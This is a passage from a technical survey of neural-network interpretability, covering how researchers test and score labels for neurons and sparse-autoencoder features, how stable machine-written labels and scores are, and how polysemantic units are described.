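A correct label can still fail a test. Setting a unit to zero may have no visible effect if other units carry the same information. Steering can push the network so far from its normal state that its output is nonsense. Swapping uses only activations that the unit actually takes, but it requires a task whose answer depends on the labelled concept. A polysemantic unit writes along the same direction whichever of its concepts activated it, so steering it could promote a mixture of outputs even if its label correctly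 names one of the inputs.

Liu and Deng removed features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by setting them to zero. From each of several layers, they tested 100 features whose weights pointed to a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of "trust". They compared each with another feature that was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length, but no coherent group of tokens. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the chosen feature changed the score of its main token more than removing the other feature did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

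This shows that a description can be right about a unit's effect, but the criteria for selecting features made success likely. The selected features' weights already pointed to the tokens the researchers measured, and only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 9B met the criteria.

### Swapping the values of labelled neurons

In 2023, Huang and colleagues used swapping to test the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Those labels had been poor predictors of activation. They sorted labels into groups by whether they referred to numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions or plurals. The groups covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the labels.

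The test used two tasks for each concept, both of which GPT-2 XL could do correctly, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". Some neurons were then given the values they had on a prompt about another country. If those neurons represented the country, the model should have named the other country's capital. Each task had 256 random pairs of prompts, and the score was the share of pairs in which the answer changed as expected.

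The researchers swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons, starting with those whose labels had the highest confidence scores. They compared the results with those from picking neurons at random and from picking the neurons that were most active on the concept's tokens and least active on the other tokens in the test prompts.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but much worse than choosing by activation. Swapping all the neurons changed the model's answers, so together they carried the relevant information. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

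Choosing neurons by their activations has an advantage over choosing them by label, because the researchers measured the activations on the test prompts themselves. Random choice is a fairer standard, and choosing by label rarely does better. However, the test doesn't show that every label was wrong. Two neurons labelled "numbers" might have different functions, such as detecting a number and comparing two numbers, so a group that shares a label may not act together on any particular task.

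### Descriptions built from outputs

Labels can also be written from a unit's outputs, which may capture effects that input-based labels miss. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first uses the model's output weights to list the tokens that a unit's direction promotes or suppresses. The second amplifies the unit on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

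They compared these descriptions with ordinary labels from top-activating examples, using neurons and sparse features from four language models. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts while amplifying the unit and one set for each of two other units. A judge model had to pick the set that matched the description, so a random guess would be right one time in three.

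Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, while output-based descriptions usually did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%. For Gemma 2, combining both kinds of evidence improved results on both tests by 6% to 10% over the best single method.

Even so, scores on the output test reached only about 66% for features of the model's main internal state and 45% to 50% for features of its neuron layers. If the judge guessed whenever it could not tell, it recognised the effects of about half of the first group and between a sixth and a quarter of the second. Some of the failures may come from the test, which the researchers describe as fairly noisy.

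Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 sparse features, considering only descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input one | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

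One feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The 41% is broadly consistent with the later study by Liu, Li and colleagues, who found different concepts on the input and output sides of most features.

Output-based descriptions can also help with features that have no top-activating examples. These "dead" features made up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 autoencoders. The researchers wrote prompts based on the promoted and suppressed tokens, which activated 62% of the dead features they tried from the main internal state but only 9% of those from neuron layers. However, a list of tokens may not describe a feature that tracks something like a word's position in the text.

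### The coffee feature and the coffin

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (January 2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 results on sparse features with a public model, Llama 3.1 8B. A language model had written the feature labels.

A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee in English, German and Japanese text, and its activation rose as sentences became more relevant to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Features labelled as representing sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved as expected, both when the model read text and when the researchers used them to steer its output.

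Other labels failed. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". Another, whose label mentioned exposure to hazards and influential experiences, also responded to exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" in that context too. In these cases, each feature's activations and effects matched each other but not the label, so examining varied inputs more carefully might have been enough to correct the label.

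In other cases, amplifying a feature had an unexpected effect. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting changed it to tennis. Amplifying a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at all three strengths tested.

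These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often, because Ronge and colleagues selected the examples and usually report one continuation per setting. Text generation was also partly random, so the switch to soccer might not recur with another random seed.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had already written in 2024 that automatic labels should be seen only as hypotheses about what features represent, as Ronge and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic therefore didn't present every label as fact, but if labels are hypotheses, users can't rely on one before testing it. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use features to keep AI systems safe.

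### The steering grid

A single steering experiment may not be enough to test a label. Researchers often amplify one feature at one strength and check whether the generated text fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, treat this as one cell of a larger grid. The rows are one feature, several features steered together, and a random direction that disturbs the network by a similar amount. The columns are different positive and negative strengths.

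They first varied the strength for a feature of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. They had labelled the feature "AI self-disclaimer" because many of its top contexts contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength. They counted an answer as intact if it had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase.

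| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Intact answers | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature reduced disclaimers, which fits the label, but amplifying it also reduced them. At +500, the model often replaced disclaimers with philosophical musings about thought and introspection, but only 12 of the 96 answers were intact. A standard check for repeated words missed the problem completely. Disclaimers disappeared at +1000, but this is even weaker evidence against the label because none of that text was intact.

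A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a clearer result. Moderate suppression reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. About 89% of the answers were intact. The label correctly predicts the fall in disclaimers but not the change in voice. Disclaimers and the "we" voice can occur together, as they did in the 61% of answers that still had disclaimers.

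Next, the researchers suppressed three Qwen features together: the disclaimer feature and two with labels about philosophy of mind and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. With all three suppressed, the model kept the format of a recipe but filled it with invented codes in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the network by a similar amount. The three labels don't suggest a role in writing recipes, and suppressing one feature at a time at that strength would not have revealed it. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced no such codes in 360 texts, although it often damaged the text in other ways.

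### Relabelling one feature from steered text

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then tested whether steered text would change the label given to the Qwen disclaimer feature. The labellers were separate runs of the language model Claude Opus 4.7, which were not told whether the text came from a steered model. Two read the four unsteered answers that activated the feature most. Two others read 12 texts generated with the feature steered at +500, including recipes and explanations of car engines.

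The first pair of labellers described a subject: introspective reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and purpose or life's meaning. Both labellers of the steered text instead described a style that the feature can impose on any subject, writing "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". None of the four wrote "AI self-disclaimer", so the original label was not reproduced even on unsteered text.

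The comparison exaggerates what steering reveals. The unsteered answers were all introspective, so the labellers who read them could not have seen the style spread to recipes. The researchers also added the feature's direction at every token of every text, so "applied indiscriminately" partly describes their procedure. A better comparison would have used unsteered answers to the same prompts.

The relabelling result comes from this one feature, and the test involved no human participants. The researchers also searched 50 Qwen features for other cases in which steering switched the model to a different, coherent style. Their rule flagged one feature, but steering it produced repetitive nonsense. This doesn't show that such cases are rare, because Qwen's text usually became incoherent at the steering strengths needed to change its style.

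## Machine-written labels and the scores machines give them

Sparse autoencoders now have tens of thousands of features or more, too many for people to label by hand. At 30 seconds per feature, the pace of the MILANNOTATIONS workers, one person would need about 137 hours to label an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and 12,500 hours, or about six working years, to label 1.5 million features. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that language models could label and score 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for between $1,300 and $8,500, compared with about $200,000 for earlier automatic methods.

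The usual pipeline uses two language models, or one model in two roles. The labelling model is given texts that activate a unit and writes a label. The scoring model is given the label but not those texts, and predicts how the unit responds to other texts. A program then scores the label by comparing the predictions with the unit's recorded activations.

### GPT-4 labels GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpenAI's pipeline for labelling neurons and scoring the labels by machine. GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, the researchers searched 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens and gave GPT-4 the five with the highest activations, with a number beside each token showing the neuron's activation. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts.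 The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Contractors wrote labels for comparison and also judged labels. They preferred those with higher scores, which is some evidence that the score measures quality.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* why the researchers often scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations. A polysemantic neuron may also have no simple label that fits its whole range, and the researchers wanted to know how well the method would work if that problem were solved. Using this mixture favours neurons with a dominant concept.

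Even on this easier test, neurons in layer 10 averaged only 0.147. The researchers then looked for directions that were easier to label. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to better match the label's predictions, and repeated. The resulting directions averaged 0.718 in the same layer. This suggests that poor labels are only part of the problem and that many neurons are hard to describe. But the researchers adjusted the directions to raise the same score they reported, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of how easily people could label directions found in other ways.

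Bills and colleagues also tested labels by replacing a neuron's activations with those predicted from its label. They measured how much this changed the model's output, compared with using the neuron's average activation throughout. The test took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute. Labels with errors could still score well on correlation, and Huang and colleagues later found errors in even the highest-scoring labels.

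### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers call the original scoring method "simulation" because the scoring model imitates the unit, predicting its activation at every token. Detection is simpler, since the scoring model only decides whether a passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, a program marks some words in each passage, and the scoring model decides whether the marked words fit the label.

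Suppose that a unit responds to "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Its activation is 10 on "stop" in the first two of these passages and 0 everywhere else:

- Please don't stop now
- They won't stop talking
- The bus stop moved
- We cooked some rice

The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. For fuzzing, a program makes two copies of each of the first two passages. It marks "stop" in one copy and the last word in the other. If the scoring model applies each label literally, the results are:

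| Score | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (correlation) | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Detection (balanced accuracy) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing (balanced accuracy) | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on examples whose correct answer is "yes" and on those whose correct answer is "no", so guessing gives 0.5. Fuzzing doesn't reveal the fault in the broad label because every passage comes from the unit's activating examples. The other two scores reveal it only because of the bus stop passage. In practice, the inactive passages are usually random and would rarely contain "stop". If an unrelated passage replaced the bus stop passage, the broad label would score 1.00 on all three tests. EleutherAI acknowledges this bias towards labels that are too broad.

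Simulation also takes by far the most computation. In EleutherAI's tests, scoring five examples required about 24,000 tokens of input for simulation and fewer than 800 for detection or fuzzing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation at 0.61, so the methods are related but not interchangeable. Detection and fuzzing did not correlate at all when the labels came from examples drawn at random from the full range of activations.

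The choice of activating passages can matter more than the type of score. Consider the label "A" for the unit $A + 0.5B$ from the earlier worked example. If the test uses the ten strongest inputs and ten random inactive ones, the label gets a perfect detection score. EleutherAI instead takes five activating passages from each tenth of the activation spectrum. The label would fit only 9% of those passages, so its balanced accuracy would be

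$$\frac{0.09 + 1.00}{2} \approx 0.55.$$

Someone checking a hand-written label would get a nearly perfect score or a nearly worthless one, depending on how the program chose the passages.

### Machines compared with people

The quality of early machine labels could depend heavily on how researchers presented the examples. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compared the original format, which puts a number beside every token, with four simpler ones, including plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. Five of the researchers rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the labelling model, the average rating rose from 3.49 for the original format to 4.31 for the text with a list. With GPT-4, both formats scored about 4.4. The study included only neurons whose labels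 had already scored above 0.35 in the OpenAI data, so it gives little evidence about how format affects labels for the many neurons that are harder to describe.

In 2024, EleutherAI reported that language models and people wrote similar labels for sparse features. One member of the team wrote the human labels, covering 35 features, while the models labelled 350. Larger models wrote labels that scored higher than those from smaller models. EleutherAI adds that people don't always write labels to do well on detection and fuzzing, so a label that a person finds helpful may score lower than a less helpful one.

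Atkinson and Feucht describe two other comparisons. MAIA, a system that tests its own hypotheses about units in image models, labelled artificial neurons whose meanings the researchers knew. Human judges slightly preferred its labels to those written by people. A method called SASC labelled directions in BERT, and its labels scored higher than human labels, but the comparison used SASC's own score.

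In June 2026, Jin and colleagues compared people with a newer model. They showed three annotators 15 activating examples for each of 30 sparse features from Gemma 2 2B. The annotators wrote a label for each feature and used it to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Language models did the same task, with GPT-5-mini making the predictions. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched 96.7% to 97.8% of each annotator's 450 predictions, with an average of 97.3%.

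Jin and colleagues don't correct the 97.3% match for chance, but chance is unlikely to explain it. If both sides said "yes" to a third of the passages, they would agree on about 56% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.94. If they said "yes" to only a tenth, kappa would still be about 0.85. The annotators wrote their own labels, so the result also suggests that human and machine labels led to much the same predictions.

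Agreement on individual features' scores was lower, with an average correlation of 0.74 and a range from 0.63 to 0.86. A person and a machine could agree on nearly every passage but disagree about which features had the best labels, because most features had similar scores. Most of the autoencoders in the study had average scores of about 0.92, close to the maximum. With only 15 passages per feature, one changed answer moves a score by 0.067.

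GPT-5-mini thus appears to be a good substitute for a human judge who has the same evidence. The study doesn't show whether both were right about what the unit does outside that evidence. It also doesn't report separate results for polysemantic features, where people and machines might choose different concepts.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

A score that changes with the texts is unreliable, even if the judges agree. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much each part of the pipeline matters. They labelled and scored sparse features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, aiming for about 250 active features in each experiment. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring and, unless stated otherwise, the labelling.

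They changed four things separately:

- The corpus was the Pile, C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- For the draw of examples, they made five random selections of ten passages from a feature's 100 strongest.
- The labelling model was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- For the wording, they compared each label with three paraphrases, scored on the same passages.

The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the scoring model rates how clearly each passage expresses the label. The score is high if the passages that clearly express the label also have the highest activations.

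The table shows the intraclass correlation for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
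| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall. On Apertus, its correlation reached 0.85 when the researchers switched labelling models, so the choice between these two models made little difference to a feature's score. But no score had a correlation as high as 0.5 when the corpus or the draw changed. For simulation, the correlation was close to zero when only the draw changed, so a feature's score in one run was almost useless for predicting its score in the next.

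Some of this instability affected all features together. On Pythia, the same features had an average simulation score of 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. That shift alone would lower the intraclass correlation, but the order of the features changed too. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw were no more likely than chance to be among the top ten in another. With about 250 features, two lists of ten chosen at random share 0.4 features on average. After rewording on Apertus, by contrast, the top ten for simulation and detection stayed almost the same.

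The low values for detection and fuzzing also reflect how little the features' scores differed. Across the five draws on Pythia, detection scores averaged between 0.61 and 0.63, with a standard deviation between features of only about 0.05 or 0.06. Fuzzing averages on Pythia ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 across the corpora and draws, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A test that the scoring model can barely do cannot rank features consistently, so a pipeline with an easier fuzzing task might give more stable results.

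Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as predicting an activation for every token, but in their printed prompt they request one number per text. If they used that prompt, their simulation results may not apply directly to the method of Bills and colleagues.

### Pipeline choices and autoencoder designs

Researchers often use these scores to argue that one type of autoencoder is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types on each model and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the autoencoder's design and from the pipeline. For simulation on Pythia, they attributed 50% to the draw, 38% to the corpus and 2% to the design. The largest share for design was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. The percentages in the main text and the appendix differ somewhat, but in both, pipeline choices account for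 more of the variation than design does, for every score and both models.

These percentages depend on what the researchers chose to vary. They deliberately included a corpus of computer code, which is very different from web text, but the three autoencoder designs they compared were related. The pipeline's share is also the sum of four sources of variation. A study with more varied autoencoders and more similar corpora might attribute more of the variation to autoencoder design.

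In direct comparisons on Pythia, the largest difference between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations, on the simulation score. The same two designs differed by only 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing. A researcher who used one score, one corpus and one draw could therefore report a clear winner between designs that barely differ on another score.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting a difference. They also suggest publishing the corpus, the number of examples, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability. They tested only one scoring model and one layer of each network. The scoring model also wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the results for wording look better.

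### Counting marks instead of reading labels

Rerunning the pipeline can't reveal a fault that occurs in every run. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such faults in public scoring data by asking how well a simple rule could do if it knew how a program had built the test items but never saw the label.

On Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels and activations, a fuzzing test for a GPT-2 autoencoder typically contains 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. In each activating passage, the program marks every token with at least 30% of that passage's highest activation. In each inactive passage, it marks $n$ randomly placed tokens, where $n$ is the average number of tokens with any activation per activating passage, rounded up to a whole number.

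This reveals the answers because some active tokens fall below the 30% threshold. Suppose a unit is active on three tokens in every activating passage, but only one or two of them reach the threshold. Those passages have one or two marks, while every inactive passage has three. Anyone who knows that $n = 3$ can answer "no" whenever there are three marks and "yes" otherwise, without reading the passages. Across the GPT-2 tests, inactive passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating passages averaged 1.9.

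Chen applied this rule to 1,001 scoring runs for 500 randomly chosen features. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. The rule has an advantage because it uses the value of $n$. A version that uses only the marks in each run scored 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs for the newer model Gemma 2 2B, the rule that uses $n$ scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794, but the results were too uncertain to establish whether the version without $n$ also outperformed the language models.

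The website did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the published code. It is not known which version of the code the website used, but his reconstruction reproduced the order of the items in all 2,030 stored runs, which is good evidence that it is right.

The rule's high score does not mean that the language models were counting marks. Chen built new tests in which activating and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, while the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scoring models, changed by only 0.001. That model evidently wasn't relying on the marks, and its score may well have come from reading the label. But the original score of 0.838 can't show this by itself, because a rule that ignores the label did better on the original tests.

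### Position and order as clues

Chen found similar clues in the data used for simulation. Most of Neuronpedia's stored passages are 17 tokens long, and the program centres them on the strongest activation. Always predicting a high activation on the ninth token and zero elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the actual activations.

In the data that Bills and colleagues published, the order of the excerpts reveals which ones strongly activate the neuron, because each test lists five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest scored 0.227, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it couldn't have used it. But the rule's score shows that a predictor can do fairly well by recognising which excerpts activate the unit, even if it can't identify which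 words do.

The simulation score can be split into these two abilities:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} + r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta$$

Here $r_w$ measures how well the predictions match differences between tokens within excerpts, and $r_b$ measures how well they match the excerpts' averages. The share of the actual variance that lies between excerpts is $\eta^2$, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. Predicting each excerpt's true average for every token in it would score exactly $\eta$, which averaged 0.288 across the 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's score. A label such as "texts about cooking" can legitimately raise the between-excerpt part of the score, but only the within-excerpt part tests whether a label identifies the right words.

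Machine scores can still depend on the label. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, on new passages cut at random places so that position gave no clue. Jev's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels from other features. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within passages. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the correct labels and 0.019 with the wrong ones.

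Chen says that his results do not show that published rankings are wrong. For 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored passages and on the new ones had a rank correlation of 0.732, so the order was broadly similar. For one pair of autoencoders with a published difference in fuzzing scores, removing the clue from the marks hardly changed the difference. But the ranking test was not very sensitive. When Chen deliberately added a clue to half of the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the published rankings are right.

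### Random networks and random directions

High scores may also be weak evidence of what a network has learned. Chen cites two 2026 studies that tested this. Heap and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions that had random feature directions. In both studies, the random version scored close to the trained one.

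The results resemble an earlier finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that people saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for BERT's neurons. Both findings cast doubt on treating a high score as evidence that the network learned a meaningful concept.

The narrower claim that a label predicts activation can hold even in an untrained language model. Such a model still receives different numbers for different words, so some of its units may respond mainly to one word. If a unit responds to "stop", the label "the word 'stop'" is true whether or not the network learned anything. Chen's comparison with labels from other features supports this distinction, because Jev and Llama did much worse when the label was wrong. A score can therefore help choose between labels without showing that the unit matters to the network.

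### Checking a hand-written label by machine

A single machine score is hard to interpret on its own. Machine scores are most useful for comparing two labels for the same unit, using the same passages and scoring model. This avoids the two largest sources of instability that van der Ben and colleagues found. A third label taken from an unrelated unit shows what score a wrong label would get, and a rule such as counting marks shows what score is possible with no label.

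To find out which units in a network have good labels, a researcher has to repeat the test and average the results. If one run has an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of $m$ runs:

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Based on the detection results for different draws, reaching 0.75 would take 14 runs on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. These are rough guides, because van der Ben and colleagues wrote a new label for every draw, while a hand-written label would stay the same. For simulation, the estimated correlation was slightly below zero, so the formula gives no reason to expect averaging to help.

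Repeating a badly designed test also can't correct its flaws. The activating passages should come from the full range of activation strengths, and the inactive ones should include near misses such as "bus stop". In the DECODE study, automatic scores missed most of the noisy features, so even a good score on a well-designed test would not show that a person would find the unit clear.

A low score isn't enough to reject a hand-written label. EleutherAI examined a sparse feature that was active on unrelated function words and punctuation but made the model more likely to write "she" and "her". A person who studied its output might label it "promotes female pronouns". That label would be informative about the feature's effect on the output, but it would score badly on simulation, detection and fuzzing, because all three measure only how well a label predicts which inputs activate the feature.

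## Giving a polysemantic unit more than one label

A single short label can't fully describe a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts. One remedy is to replace the unit with sparse features and label those. Another is to keep the unit and list several concepts in its label, sometimes with a number for how strongly each one activates the unit.

### Logical combinations

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) labelled neurons with formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not", such as "cat or dog". They studied the 512 neurons in the last layer of an image model that recognises scenes. Their test images came with 1,105 concepts marked pixel by pixel, and they treated a neuron as active only on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. Their program started from single concepts, added one more at each step and kept the ten formulas with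 the highest intersection over union (IoU).

The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. The neuron apparently responds to most kinds of sports field, and "bullring" was the closest single concept on the list.

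Because the program discards most partial formulas, it can miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. They found that when the marked concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the usual search were not the best.

### Separate labels for separate ranges

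A formula that describes only a neuron's top 0.5% of activations leaves out the rest. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a neuron's activations into five ranges and find a three-concept formula for each. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings at higher activations.

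They judged about 85% of 128 neurons to be polysemantic across the whole activation range, whereas Mu and Andreas reported 31% for the strongest activations. Both figures rest on personal judgement, and someone who reads five formulas has more chances to find two that seem unrelated. In the lowest range, most neurons also received labels such as "black or blue or grey". Neurons in untrained networks received the same kind of label, so these labels aren't evidence of what a network has learned.

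Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, start from known concepts instead. If a neuron's activations for a concept have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they assign the concept the range

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma].$$

The ranges were tested by trying to make Llama 3.2 3B unable to recognise one of 14 categories of article. In a late layer, 30% of the neurons were set to zero, either always or only when their activation fell in the category's range. Accuracy on the chosen category dropped by about 99 percentage points with either method. Accuracy on the other categories dropped by 91 points when the neurons were always set to zero, and by 66 points when they were set to zero only within the range.

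The ranges therefore separate the categories somewhat, but the 66-point loss suggests that they overlap a lot. For two bell curves of equal width, such ranges avoid overlapping only if the means are at least five standard deviations apart. If the means are two standard deviations apart, about 69% of each concept's activations fall into both ranges.

### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, give each concept a weight, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The predicted activation on an input $x$ is

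$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of concept $c_i$ and $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the input contains it, as estimated by a person or an image model.

Suppose that a unit's activation is 3 for a photograph of a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both together. Someone who had seen only photographs with one animal might assign "cat" the range from 1.5 to 2.5 and "dog" the range from 2.5 to 3.5. The three forms of label then make these predictions about a new photograph:

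| New photograph | "Dog or cat" | Range labels | "3 × dog + 2 × cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | Active | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3 |
| A cat | Active | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 |
| Both | Active | Two conflicting ranges | 5 |
| Neither | Inactive | Below 1.5 | 0 |

The weighted label does best here because the unit adds its concepts together. If the unit responded only when both animals were present, "dog and cat" would be the right label. A weighted sum would be wrong for that unit, because if it predicted a high activation for the two animals together, it would also have to predict some activation for at least one of them alone.

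Naming the second concept can matter more than getting the weights right. For the unit $A + 0.5B$ from the earlier example, the label "A or B" had a correlation of 0.84 with the activations, compared with 0.73 for "B" alone. Adding the correct weights raised the correlation only to 0.87.

Oikarinen and Weng argue for labels that cover the whole activation range because a neuron's strongest activations account for little of its effect. They switched off each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 and measured how the predictions changed on 50,000 photographs. The 15 photographs that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds and more weakly to dogs, so methods that used only the top photographs missed the dogs.

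To keep labels short, Linear Explanations adds a concept only if it improves the correlation on separate photographs by more than 0.02, and it stops at ten concepts. For ResNet-50, the labels averaged 4.7 concepts and had a correlation of 0.38 with the activations on new photographs, compared with 0.19 for the best single-label method, CLIP-Dissect. The score also roughly doubled for the image model ViT-B/16, from 0.17 to 0.35, although its labels averaged only 1.8 concepts. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from fitting labels to the whole range of activations rather than from their length. Linear Explanations later came first in the comparison in *Beyond Top Activations*.

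### PRISM

All these methods choose from fixed sets of concepts. PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) presented in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, writes several labels in free text:

1. A program runs web texts through a language model and ranks them by the unit's average activation. It takes 1,000 texts, evenly spaced by rank, from the top 1%.
2. Another model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups.
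3. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 texts in each group that activate the unit most and writes a label for the group.
4. A program calculates the average similarity between the five labels. A low value suggests that the unit is polysemantic.

OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

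To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these activates the unit more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. They compared PRISM with the single labels of Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other models, using about 60 units from each model:

| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single label |
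|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Sparse features, GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Sparse features, Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

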